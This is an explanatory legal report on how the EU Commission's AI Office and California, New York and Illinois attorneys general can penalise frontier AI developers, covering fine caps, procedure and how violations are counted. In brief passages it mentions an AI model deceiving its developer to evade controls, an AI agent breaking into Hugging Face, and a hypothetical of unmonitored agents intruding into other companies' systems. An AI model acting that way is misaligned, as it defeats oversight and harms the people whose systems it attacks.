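# Penalties and enforcement capacity for frontier AI: the EU AI Office and US state attorneys general

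## Who enforces frontier AI rules in the EU and in the US states?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models of their time. They can write software, answer expert questions and work through long tasks with little supervision. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) adopted laws that require the handful of companies building these models to document how they handle the models' dangers and to report serious incidents. In the EU, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can penalize companies that break these laws, acting through its AI Office. In the states, the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can ask a court to impose a penalty. By early December 2026, the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information, and California had sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

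The Commission investigates a company, decides that it broke the rules and fines it, and a court reviews the decision afterwards if the company challenges it. A state attorney general can also investigate, but must persuade a court that the company broke the law before the company owes any penalty.

### The Commission decides, then courts review

The EU's AI Act covers many uses of AI, and national authorities help enforce much of it. One chapter sets rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, have extra duties.

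*Article 88*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce this chapter and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the AI Office as having "sole authority" over the rules for these models. That wording can mislead a little, because the AI Office is not a separate agency. The Act defines it as a function of the Commission, and the Commission imposes the fines. The legislators centralised the task to pool expertise at EU level, according to *Recital 162*, on the European Commission's site, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles.

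If the AI Office suspects that a provider skipped a risk assessment, it can request documents and information, obtain access to the model for an evaluation, and require the provider to correct the problem, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In serious cases it can ask the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before the Commission can fine a provider, *Article 101* of the AI Act requires it to send the provider its preliminary findings, give the provider an opportunity to be heard, and find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In setting it, the Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

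No judge approves the fine in advance, but a provider can challenge it at the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Act gives the court "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount, so it may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under *Recital 169*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the court can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, not only fines.

Providers of models that came to market from 2 August 2025 onwards have had to comply since that date, but the AI Office could not enforce the rules for the first year. It could engage with providers informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, but has been able to compel them only since 2 August 2026.

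### An attorney general has to win in court

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces its text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Under that text, a large frontier developer that commits one of the listed breaches faces a civil penalty, which is money that a court orders a defendant to pay the state without a criminal conviction. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty.

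A large frontier developer is one that develops the largest models and has annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to publish a short transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and refrain from materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty section does not mention smaller developers, so they do not face its penalties for breaching these duties.

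New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025, then signed a negotiated final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois came third with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In all three states, the court sets the penalty based on the severity of the violation. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York and Illinois.

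Private citizens cannot collect these penalties. New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits. Wilson Sonsini points out that California's statute has no express bar, and it lets employees who raise safety concerns sue over retaliation. The attorneys general also keep their existing powers. SB 53 adds to existing law without limiting it, so California's attorney general can still use the Unfair Competition Law, the state's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

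The main difference is that a company fined by the Commission must sue to overturn the fine, while a US state must sue to obtain a penalty in the first place. Unless the company settles, the state has to prove its case to a court that owes it no deference. A small exception applies in New York and Illinois, where large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contact persons. If they don't, the responsible agency can impose a daily charge itself, after notice and a hearing.

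### Which duties carry a penalty

The table covers only the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, not the rest of that Act.

| Law | Who enforces | From when | Duties that carry a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (EU) | European Commission, through the AI Office | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026; models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | All providers: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data. Models with systemic risk: risk assessment and mitigation, security, incident reports. Also: truthful answers to requests for information, access to the model |
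| SB 53 (California) | Attorney general | 1 January 2026 | Publishing and following a safety framework, sending in summaries of risk assessments, incident reports, truthful statements |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Attorney general | 1 January 2027 | As in California |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Attorney general | Disclosure statement from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit |

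The EU AI Act directly requires a provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks and protect the model, and a provider that fails to do so breaches the Act. The states instead hold developers to their own published commitments. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework describing how it approaches ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside evaluators, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer must then comply with its framework. A state can therefore seek a penalty when a company does not take a security measure it promised, but it would find it much harder to penalize a company that promised little and did what it promised.

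New York's framework requirements may be slightly stricter than California's. Both states cover the same ten topics, but New York's text requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one (New York State Senate, 2026), while California's uses only "describes" and "approaches". *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the two states' requirements identical. It is unclear whether a court would give the difference in wording any weight.

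The table also uses "truthful statements" in two senses. In the EU, the offence is supplying the Commission with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. In the states, it is making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. A developer has a defence to this state offence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

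Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, have access to unredacted documents, and state whether the developer substantially complied. Failing to commission the audit is itself a violation.

### The bodies that receive reports but do not sue

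In Europe the office that supervises the providers is also the one that builds the case. California and New York split the two jobs.

Under California's SB 53, frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. Large frontier developers must also send the agency summaries of how they assess the risks of using their models inside the company, normally every three months. The agency reviews the incident reports and, from 2027, publishes an anonymised yearly digest. It may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. It cannot sue, and SB 53 does not require it to forward anything to the attorney general, although the attorney general does receive reports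 from the developers' employees.

New York put a new office inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Developers must report incidents to it within 72 hours. The original bill would have let the attorney general obtain the unredacted safety plans, but according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the final version sends the reports to the new office instead. The office can write rules, including rules that require further reports, and the large developers pay its running costs. When it receives an incident report, it "shall consider" passing it to the attorney general but does not have to do so. The only penalty it can impose itself is the daily charge over disclosure statements.

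In Illinois, incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general at the same time, within 72 hours. In California and New York, by contrast, a report could in principle stay with an agency that has no power to sue over it, without the official who can sue knowing it exists.

### Why both reach the same companies

All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their heavier duties apply only to companies that also meet the $500 million revenue threshold. Very few companies meet both thresholds. MultiState (2025), writing about SB 53, gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples.

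The location of a company's head office hardly affects whether these rules apply to it. The RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in New York. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concludes that the state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in one of the three states, and therefore practically every major frontier developer in the world. The AI Act similarly applies to companies that place a model on the EU market.

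The EU AI Act's basic duties have no revenue threshold, so they reach smaller companies than the US state laws do. The largest companies covered are much the same. The best public list of them is the signatories to the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show its compliance in some other way.

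OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, Google and Meta a short drive to the south. Of the companies on the list only Mistral, in Paris, is European. The Commission thus supervises an industry that is mostly abroad, and California's attorney general supervises one that is mostly at home. (The legislators in Albany saw it differently. SB 53 opens with the finding that California leads the world in AI innovation, and the RAISE Act repeats the sentence with "New York" in its place.)

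### What capacity means

How likely a developer is to pay a penalty set out in law depends on the enforcer's capacity. Capacity here covers three things.

An enforcer first needs the legal power to obtain evidence, because the company holds most of what would prove a breach, including test results, internal messages and the model itself. The AI Act provides its own powers for this, and a provider that refuses a request for information risks a fine for the refusal alone. SB 53 has no comparable section, so an attorney general relies on investigative subpoenas under general state law, which can compel documents or testimony before any lawsuit.

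Enforcers need staff who can understand the evidence. Under the state laws, for example, a critical safety incident can occur when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside any test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Someone has to read the logs and judge whether that happened. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people at the AI Office work on enforcement, and argued that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

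Enforcement capacity also includes readiness to act, since an enforcer with the means may still hold back. According to Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office has described "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its preferred first step, with formal powers in reserve. That may be sensible for a young office that needs the companies' cooperation, but critics worry that it will become a habit. Researchers and civil-society groups, including SaferAI, wrote to the Commission's leadership before August 2026 urging it to use the new powers early, and Touzet expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. In July, days before those powers took effect, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, described Europe's response as "silence".

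The attorneys general are also free to wait, and political pressure, including federal attempts to override the state laws, affects their choice. Readiness to act matters more here than in many other fields because no other enforcer can step in. If the Commission does not act on a breach of the general-purpose model rules, no national authority can fine the provider, and if an attorney general declines to sue under SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, nobody else can collect the penalty.

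## How large a fine can the European Commission impose?

The maximum EU fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. For companies with turnover above €500 million, the 3 percent figure applies, so the maximum grows with turnover and has no fixed limit in euros. For a start-up with €10 million in turnover, the maximum is €15 million, which is more than its turnover for the year, although any fine must be proportionate.

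### What the Commission can punish

Article 101 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, allows a fine for four kinds of conduct:

- infringing the Act's rules for these providers, for example by skipping a required risk assessment;
- failing to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failing to carry out a measure that the Commission requested, such as reducing a risk;
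- failing to give the Commission access to a model that it wants to evaluate.

Only the first of these requires a fault in how the provider built, documented or protected its model.

The requirement of intent or negligence applies to all four, and Article 101 defines neither word. Either should be easy to show when a provider ignores a request for information. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, each request must specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, so the provider can hardly plead ignorance. Intent or negligence is harder to show when the duty is open-ended. A provider that missed a danger in its risk assessment can argue that a careful developer would have missed it too, and the Commission would then need enough technical knowledge to show otherwise.

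### Where the 1 percent figure comes from

Article 101 sets the same cap, 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, for all four kinds of conduct, and the Mondaq commentary supports this reading. Joel Christoph, writing in Lawfare in May 2026, mistakenly gave a lower maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million for ignoring an information request or denying access to a model. He was not describing an older version of Article 101, since the Commission's text marks the passages changed by the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that the European Parliament and the Council adopted in July, and Article 101 has no such mark.

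EduVerse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an online guide to the consolidated text, confirms in its list of ceilings that the lower figures come from Article 99(5). Article 99 covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, rather than the models that power them. Its 1 percent tier applies to a company that misleads a national authority or a notified body (an organisation that checks products against EU rules).

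Model developers can still fall under that tier. Under the amended Article 75, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, the AI Office also supervises most AI systems whose developer, or a company in the same undertaking, made the underlying model. A chatbot that runs on its developer's own model would normally qualify. For these systems, *Article 75c*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, puts false answers to the AI Office in the 1 percent tier and failure to comply with its decisions in the 3 percent tier. A company would therefore risk three times the percentage for misleading the AI Office about its model as for misleading it about its chatbot.

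### How the Commission sets the amount

Article 101 sets no starting percentage or scale for fines. The Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be both proportionate and "dissuasive". These last two requirements can conflict when a company is very rich, because a fine large enough to deter it may look disproportionate to a late or incomplete answer to a request for information.

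When setting a fine, the Commission considers commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice or during a structured dialogue, a formal conversation with the AI Office about a suspected problem. If the provider promises in that dialogue to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case by changing their conduct, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

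Article 101 does not specify that commitments lower the fine. A provider that kept its commitments would have a good case for a reduction. A provider that signed the Code and then ignored it might fare worse than one that never signed, because its signature would show that it knew what the Commission expected. That would make negligence, or even intent, easier to prove.

The Commission can still find that a signatory to a code of practice broke the Act, because a recital of the Digital Omnibus describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and states that they create no presumption of conformity. Signing may bring a more tangible benefit before any such finding. According to Christoph, the Commission promises signatories greater trust in its guidelines and warns other providers to expect more requests for information.

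The same conduct can also break several EU laws. For example, an AI assistant that a social network builds into its platform could breach both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under another recital of the Omnibus, the authorities in such cases should respect the rule against punishing anyone twice for the same offence. They should also take account of earlier final fines for the same conduct, so that the total stays proportionate. Recitals guide interpretation but are not themselves binding, and this one concerns AI systems on very large platforms. A model provider could still invoke the underlying principle.

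### Whose turnover counts

Many frontier developers belong to larger groups, and Article 101 does not settle whether the group's turnover counts. It refers only to providers and "their" turnover. For a group with €100 billion in turnover that develops its models in a subsidiary with €400 million, the cap would be €15 million if only the subsidiary's turnover counts and €3 billion if the whole group's does.

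Companies can use the wording to argue for the smaller figure. Article 99(4), as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 99 Penalties*, measures the turnover of an offender that is "an undertaking", a term that in EU competition law can include a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls. Article 101 does not use that word. The amended Article 75 distinguishes "the same provider" from providers in the same undertaking, which suggests that the legislators knew how to refer to a group when they meant one.

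But a cap based on the subsidiary alone would let a group choose its own maximum fine by deciding which company puts the model on the market, and a fine of €15 million would hardly dissuade a group of that size. Christoph's illustration uses the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, without discussing the point. The Commission will probably argue for group turnover, and the Court of Justice may have to decide. The answer matters a great deal for Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, but little for a company such as Anthropic, whose main business is its models. SB 53's revenue threshold avoids this doubt by expressly counting affiliates.

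The maximum fine also depends on which year's revenue is used, and Article 101 does not specify which event the "preceding" financial year precedes. In competition cases, it is normally the year before the Commission's decision, not the year before the breach. If the same reading applies here, a developer's maximum fine could triple because its revenue tripled during a long investigation.

### Several breaches and daily payments

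One decision can cover several breaches, since nothing in Article 101 forbids it. The article does not make clear whether the 3 percent cap then applies to the total fine or to the fine for each breach. A provider would argue that it applies to the total, because the article allows fines "not exceeding" 3 percent and has no rule for adding them up. The Commission could avoid the dispute by adopting separate decisions, for instance one on a refusal to answer questions and a later one on the safety failure that the answers revealed. The total would still have to be proportionate. Article 101 does not multiply a fine by the number of users or incidents, whereas the US state penalties depend on the number of violations.

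Periodic penalty payments, which add up for each day that a company fails to comply, are a separate matter. Article 101 mentions them once, in the sentence on how to fix "the fine or periodic penalty payment". Yet the power it grants the Commission is only a power to fine, and it sets no daily rate. The phrase looks like a leftover from drafting. (The very next sentence, on commitments, has lost its verb.)

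Article 75c explicitly grants a power to impose daily payments for AI systems under the AI Office's supervision. It lists the orders that these payments can enforce and caps them at 5 percent, apparently of average daily income or turnover. The better reading is therefore that the Commission can impose daily payments over a developer's chatbot but not over the model underneath. A provider that refuses to hand over documents about its model risks one large fine, which can be larger if the refusal lasts longer, but it does not face daily payments in the meantime. That gives the Commission less leverage when it needs an answer quickly.

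### From preliminary findings to the Court

Article 101 required the Commission to adopt detailed rules of procedure before it used its power to fine. It did so in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, dated 20 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, the regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers did.

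Before the Commission formally opens proceedings, the AI Office can ask questions and evaluate a model, and in urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures. Once the Commission has opened proceedings and believes the provider broke the rules, it sends the provider its preliminary findings.

The provider can ask to see the file only at that point. It receives every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets blacked out. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, but they may not show it to the provider that hired them. Neither the provider nor these experts can see the Commission's internal documents.

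The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, and the Commission can extend the deadline if the provider gives good reasons. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, so a dispute about whether a developer tested a model properly, for example, would be argued largely in writing. Three weeks is short for a question like that, though a large developer will usually have learned of the problem during the earlier requests and dialogues.

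The Commission then either imposes a fine or closes the case, with no deadline for deciding. It may reopen a closed case if the provider breaks binding commitments, if the decision to close was based on misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it stops. Each request for information, request for model access or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years. If a provider ended a breach in September 2026 and received a request about it in August 2031, it could still face a fine in the summer of 2036.

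A provider can challenge the fine in the General Court, the lower of the two courts that make up the Court of Justice of the European Union, and then appeal on points of law. In most cases against the Commission, the judges can only uphold or annul a decision, but they have unlimited jurisdiction over these fines, which lets them change the amount. A provider that considers its fine excessive therefore takes a small risk by suing, because the judges may raise it. The time limits for imposing a fine stop running while the case is in court, so the Commission may still have time to adopt a new decision if it loses on a procedural point.

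The Commission has five years to enforce payment after the decision becomes final. This period restarts when the Commission acts to collect the fine, and it pauses while the provider has been given time to pay or a court has suspended enforcement.

### Models from before August 2025

Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines, quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land, that these providers "may face various challenges" in meeting that deadline.

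The extra time applies to each model separately, so a developer can be liable today for a model it released in 2026 while one of its older models is still exempt. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to work out each model's status and record their reasoning. The exemption matters less every month because frontier developers release new models often, and their most capable current models were all released after the cutoff. It may matter more for older models that businesses have built into their products and are slow to replace.

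In the first year, providers of newer models had duties but the Commission could not yet fine them. The Commission can fine a provider for a breach that continued past 2 August 2026. A provider that ended its breach before then, for example in March 2026, could object that no fine existed at the time, and no court has yet ruled on that objection.

### How the cap compares with other EU caps

Three percent is low by the standards of EU digital law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows fines of up to 4 percent of turnover, and the Digital Services Act allows up to 6 percent. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 7 percent for the practices it bans.

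| Rules | Maximum fine | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 101: general-purpose AI models | 3 percent or €15 million | Commission |
| AI Act, Article 99(3): prohibited AI practices | 7 percent or €35 million | National authorities, or the Commission for systems the AI Office supervises |
| AI Act, Article 99(4): most other duties for AI systems | 3 percent or €15 million | As for prohibited practices |
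| AI Act, Article 99(5): misleading information about AI systems | 1 percent or €7.5 million | As for prohibited practices |
| Digital Services Act | 6 percent | Commission, for the largest platforms |
| GDPR | 4 percent | National data protection authorities |

A law that allows fines of a higher percentage is not always tougher. Christoph argues that splitting GDPR enforcement among national authorities in 27 countries, some of them short of staff, has slowed it. Article 101 avoids that problem by giving every case to the Commission, which also enforces the Digital Services Act directly against the largest platforms.

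The 7 percent cap can also apply to frontier developers through their products. The Digital Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. If a developer's image generator ran on its own model and broke that ban, Article 75c would let the Commission fine the developer up to 7 percent of turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to manage the model's systemic risks.

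## How large a penalty can California, New York or Illinois seek?

California can seek up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These maximums do not rise with a developer's revenue. But none of the three laws limits the total or defines what counts as one violation, so the amount a state can seek depends largely on how a court counts violations.

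### What the penalty clauses cover

California's SB 53 penalises failure to publish or submit a "compliant" document, so the state can also act when a document exists but omits something SB 53 requires (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). New York's penalty clause (New York State Senate, *Section 1427 Violations*, 2026) and Illinois's SB 315, enacted as *Public Act 104-0538* (Illinois General Assembly), use the same wording.

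The penalty clauses apply only to the breaches they list. SB 53, for example, requires developers to review their frameworks every year, but its penalty clause does not list skipping the review. California could still seek a penalty if a developer's framework promised a yearly review, because failing to follow the framework is a listed breach.

The penalty clauses in the three state laws do not mention intent or negligence, whereas the Commission must find one or the other before it can fine a provider. A developer's state of mind may still affect the amount, since all three laws scale the penalty to the severity of the violation, which none of them defines. To judge severity, a California court might use the factors that the state's Unfair Competition Law lists for its own penalties, such as how long the misconduct lasted, whether it was wilful and how much the defendant owns.

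New York also expressly lets a developer argue that another person or factor caused the harm. If a hacker stole a developer's model weights, the developer could use this argument to seek a lower penalty, but it is unlikely to excuse a failure to report the theft.

The New York and Illinois laws do not define when a violation counts as a later one. If every violation after the first counts, either state could seek up to $28 million in a lawsuit over ten violations. If a violation counts only when a court has already penalised the developer, the maximum would be $10 million, the same as in California.

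New York and Illinois charge developers $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's new office can add any unpaid part of the developer's share of its running costs. Illinois has the same rule and also applies the daily charge to false information until the developer corrects it. At $1,000 a day, the charge would take almost three years to reach $1 million. But the Illinois charge comes on top of any other penalty, and a disclosure statement is arguably a document that the developer must "transmit" under the Act. The attorney general could therefore also seek up to $1 million for the same missing statement.

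### How the maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53 on the same subject. His veto message still said that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable" (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). SB 53 did not yet specify a penalty when the committee analyzed it in July 2025. A later draft set the maximum at $10 million, and by September legislators had cut it to $1 million.

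In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the cut among several changes meant "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, dropped the outside audits that would have been required from 2030, and added the defence for good-faith statements. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill. Three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended further. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

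The wider dispute was about how much regulation the evidence justified. The bill's supporters included AI safety groups, labour organisations and Anthropic. Critics argued that there was too little evidence of catastrophic risk and that early rules could stifle innovation. The committee countered by citing the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warned that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. Neither argument implies a particular maximum penalty, but a low one is consistent with a bill that the committee described as "very light-touch" and that relies mainly on transparency.

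New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with maximums of $10 million and $30 million. Governor Hochul then negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, she reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, as in California, so the $3 million looks like a compromise. The higher sums remained in the law until the March 2026 amendment, but they never applied to anyone because the Act takes effect in 2027.

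Morrison Foerster describes the amendment as bringing New York's law closer to California's, which may make compliance easier for companies that operate in both states. The similarity probably mattered in December 2025 because, eight days before Hochul signed the Act, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, partly on the grounds that companies should not face 50 different sets of rules.

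Illinois adopted New York's reduced penalty amounts in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois Act as largely modelled on the California and New York laws, apart from its audit requirement.

### What is one violation?

Violations are easiest to count for documents that the law requires at fixed points. A developer that releases three new models without the required transparency reports has probably committed three violations of SB 53. Summaries of risks from internal use are normally due every quarter, so a developer that never submits them could commit four violations a year.

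An attorney general might argue that each day without a required document is another violation. One missing report could then cost up to $365 million a year in California. A court would probably want clearer wording to accept that argument. It looks even weaker in New York and Illinois, because legislators there expressly set a daily charge for missing disclosure statements but didn't do so for the larger penalties.

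Violations involving the frontier AI framework are harder to count. One framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, so a developer that never publishes one may have committed only one violation, even though this is among the most serious breaches of the law. A developer that publishes a detailed framework and breaks several of its promises could face several penalties, which gives developers another reason to promise little.

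How a developer words a promise may also affect the number of violations. If its framework promises a safety test before any model is used inside the company, and it skips the test for three models, a court could easily count three violations. The count is less clear if the framework promises to monitor the developer's AI agents and the monitoring fails for a month, during which fifty agents break into other companies' systems. The state could count fifty violations, while the developer would argue that there was one failure with many consequences.

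The clauses on false statements penalise a developer that "makes a statement", which suggests that courts should count violations by statement. One misleading blog post would be one violation, however many people read it.

A single event can also breach several duties. A developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the reporting rule. It may also violate its own framework, which must describe how it responds to such incidents. If it then claims publicly to have followed the framework, it has probably made a prohibited false statement. The penalty clauses do not rule out a separate penalty for each breach, though a court might consider the overlap when it assesses severity.

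In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 with its latest model release, which OpenAI denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). If the attorney general brought a case over one release, he would have to decide whether to count the release as one violation or count each promise the developer broke in making it separately.

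### How California courts have counted

Like SB 53, the Unfair Competition Law does not define what counts as a single violation. It allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each one, and courts have had to decide case by case how to count them. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)*, a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person the sellers had misled, however many false claims they made to that person.

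*People v. Johnson & Johnson* shows how large the total can become. California sued the company and its subsidiary Ethicon in 2016 over the marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant that could cause chronic pain and other severe complications. After a trial without a jury, Judge Eddie Sturgeon found in 2020 that the companies had misled doctors and patients. According to *Cal. retains over $300 million in civil penalties against J&J on appeal* (2022), a law blog summary, he found 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law, a separate California statute. At $1,250 per violation, the penalties came to almost $344 million.

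The judge could have doubled that sum, since each law allows up to $2,500 per violation. Courthouse News reported that the state had originally asked for $1 billion. One misleading advertisement can also violate both laws and be penalized under each, because the legislature made their penalties cumulative.

The state built its count from communications. A forensic accountant estimated how often the companies had sent out brochures, given presentations, visited doctors, paid for meals with them and appeared at health fairs. In April 2022 the Court of Appeal accepted the penalties for written material but struck out those for conversations:

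| | Unfair Competition Law violations | False Advertising Law violations | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial court's total | 153,351 | 121,844 | $343,993,750 |
| Struck out: sales visits | 8,191 | 6,066 | $17,821,250 |
| Struck out: meals with doctors | 8,199 | 6,029 | $17,785,000 |
| Struck out: health fairs | 2,575 | 2,505 | $6,350,000 |
| Remaining | 134,386 | 107,244 | $302,037,500 |

According to its opinion, the court would not count the sales conversations as violations because the state had no evidence of what anyone said in them. The accountant admitted that he did not know whether a particular sales visit had concerned mesh. The state had shown that the company trained its sales staff to give uniform messages, but the court would not infer from this that each of thousands of conversations was misleading. It added that a spoken statement can be a violation if the state proves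 its content. The National Association of Attorneys General's *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month* suggests that the court objected instead to treating repeated sales activities as separate communications, but the opinion does not give that reason.

By contrast, the trial judge had written a 23-page appendix explaining how each piece of written marketing was likely to deceive doctors. A state suing a frontier developer over its safety claims would be in a similarly good position, because developers make most of those claims in writing. The number of violations would be harder to settle. If a developer misdescribes its safeguards on a page that 100,000 Californians read, the maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 if the page counts as one violation and $250 million if each reader counts as one.

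The count also depends on how far back the state can go. The trial court's *Statement of Decision* gives a limit of four years for the Unfair Competition Law and three for the False Advertising Law. The companies had agreed in October 2012 to pause these time limits while the state investigated, so the four-year period reached back to October 2008. Without that agreement, years of brochures would have been too old to include in the case.

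### When a total becomes an excessive fine

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids excessive fines, and California's constitution has a similar rule. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998) that a fine is excessive if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence. In a 2005 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, the California Supreme Court said courts should consider how blameworthy the defendant was, how the penalty relates to the harm, what similar laws would impose, and whether the defendant can pay.

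Johnson & Johnson argued unsuccessfully that its penalty was excessive. The two companies' combined value, as agreed in court, was $72 billion, so the final penalty was about 0.4 percent of that. The California Supreme Court declined to review the case, as did the US Supreme Court in February 2023. This left the judgment in place, but neither court ruled on how large such a penalty may be.

The company had also told the US Supreme Court that it never had fair notice of a penalty this large, and that the threat of such penalties pushes companies to settle and discourages them from speaking about their products. California replied that the concern about speech was speculative and that each violation had cost only $1,250. The second point does not answer the objection very well, because the total was large due to the number of violations. Legal Newsline's *Massive judgment against J&J, Ethicon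 over pelvic mesh marketing stands in California* reports that the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that defends business interests in court, calculated that the penalty exceeded all other reported California awards combined.

A frontier developer could make the fair notice argument more forcefully, because SB 53's maximum penalty is 800 times what Johnson & Johnson paid per violation and the statute has no rule for counting violations. The developer could also argue that many breaches of SB 53, such as a late risk summary, harm nobody directly. The state would answer that the legislature wanted these documents to prevent disasters, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

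A company that earns more than $500 million a year is unlikely to reduce a penalty by arguing that it cannot pay. A single penalty of $1 million, scaled to severity, should withstand a constitutional challenge. The risk begins when a state multiplies that sum by hundreds of days, users or incidents, so the way courts count violations may limit the total before the Constitution does.

### What the general laws add

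The penalty clauses of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 authorise only monetary penalties, not injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something). A state therefore cannot use them to make a developer publish a missing framework or stop using a model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed injunctions, but the final text does not. The European Commission has powers comparable to an injunction.

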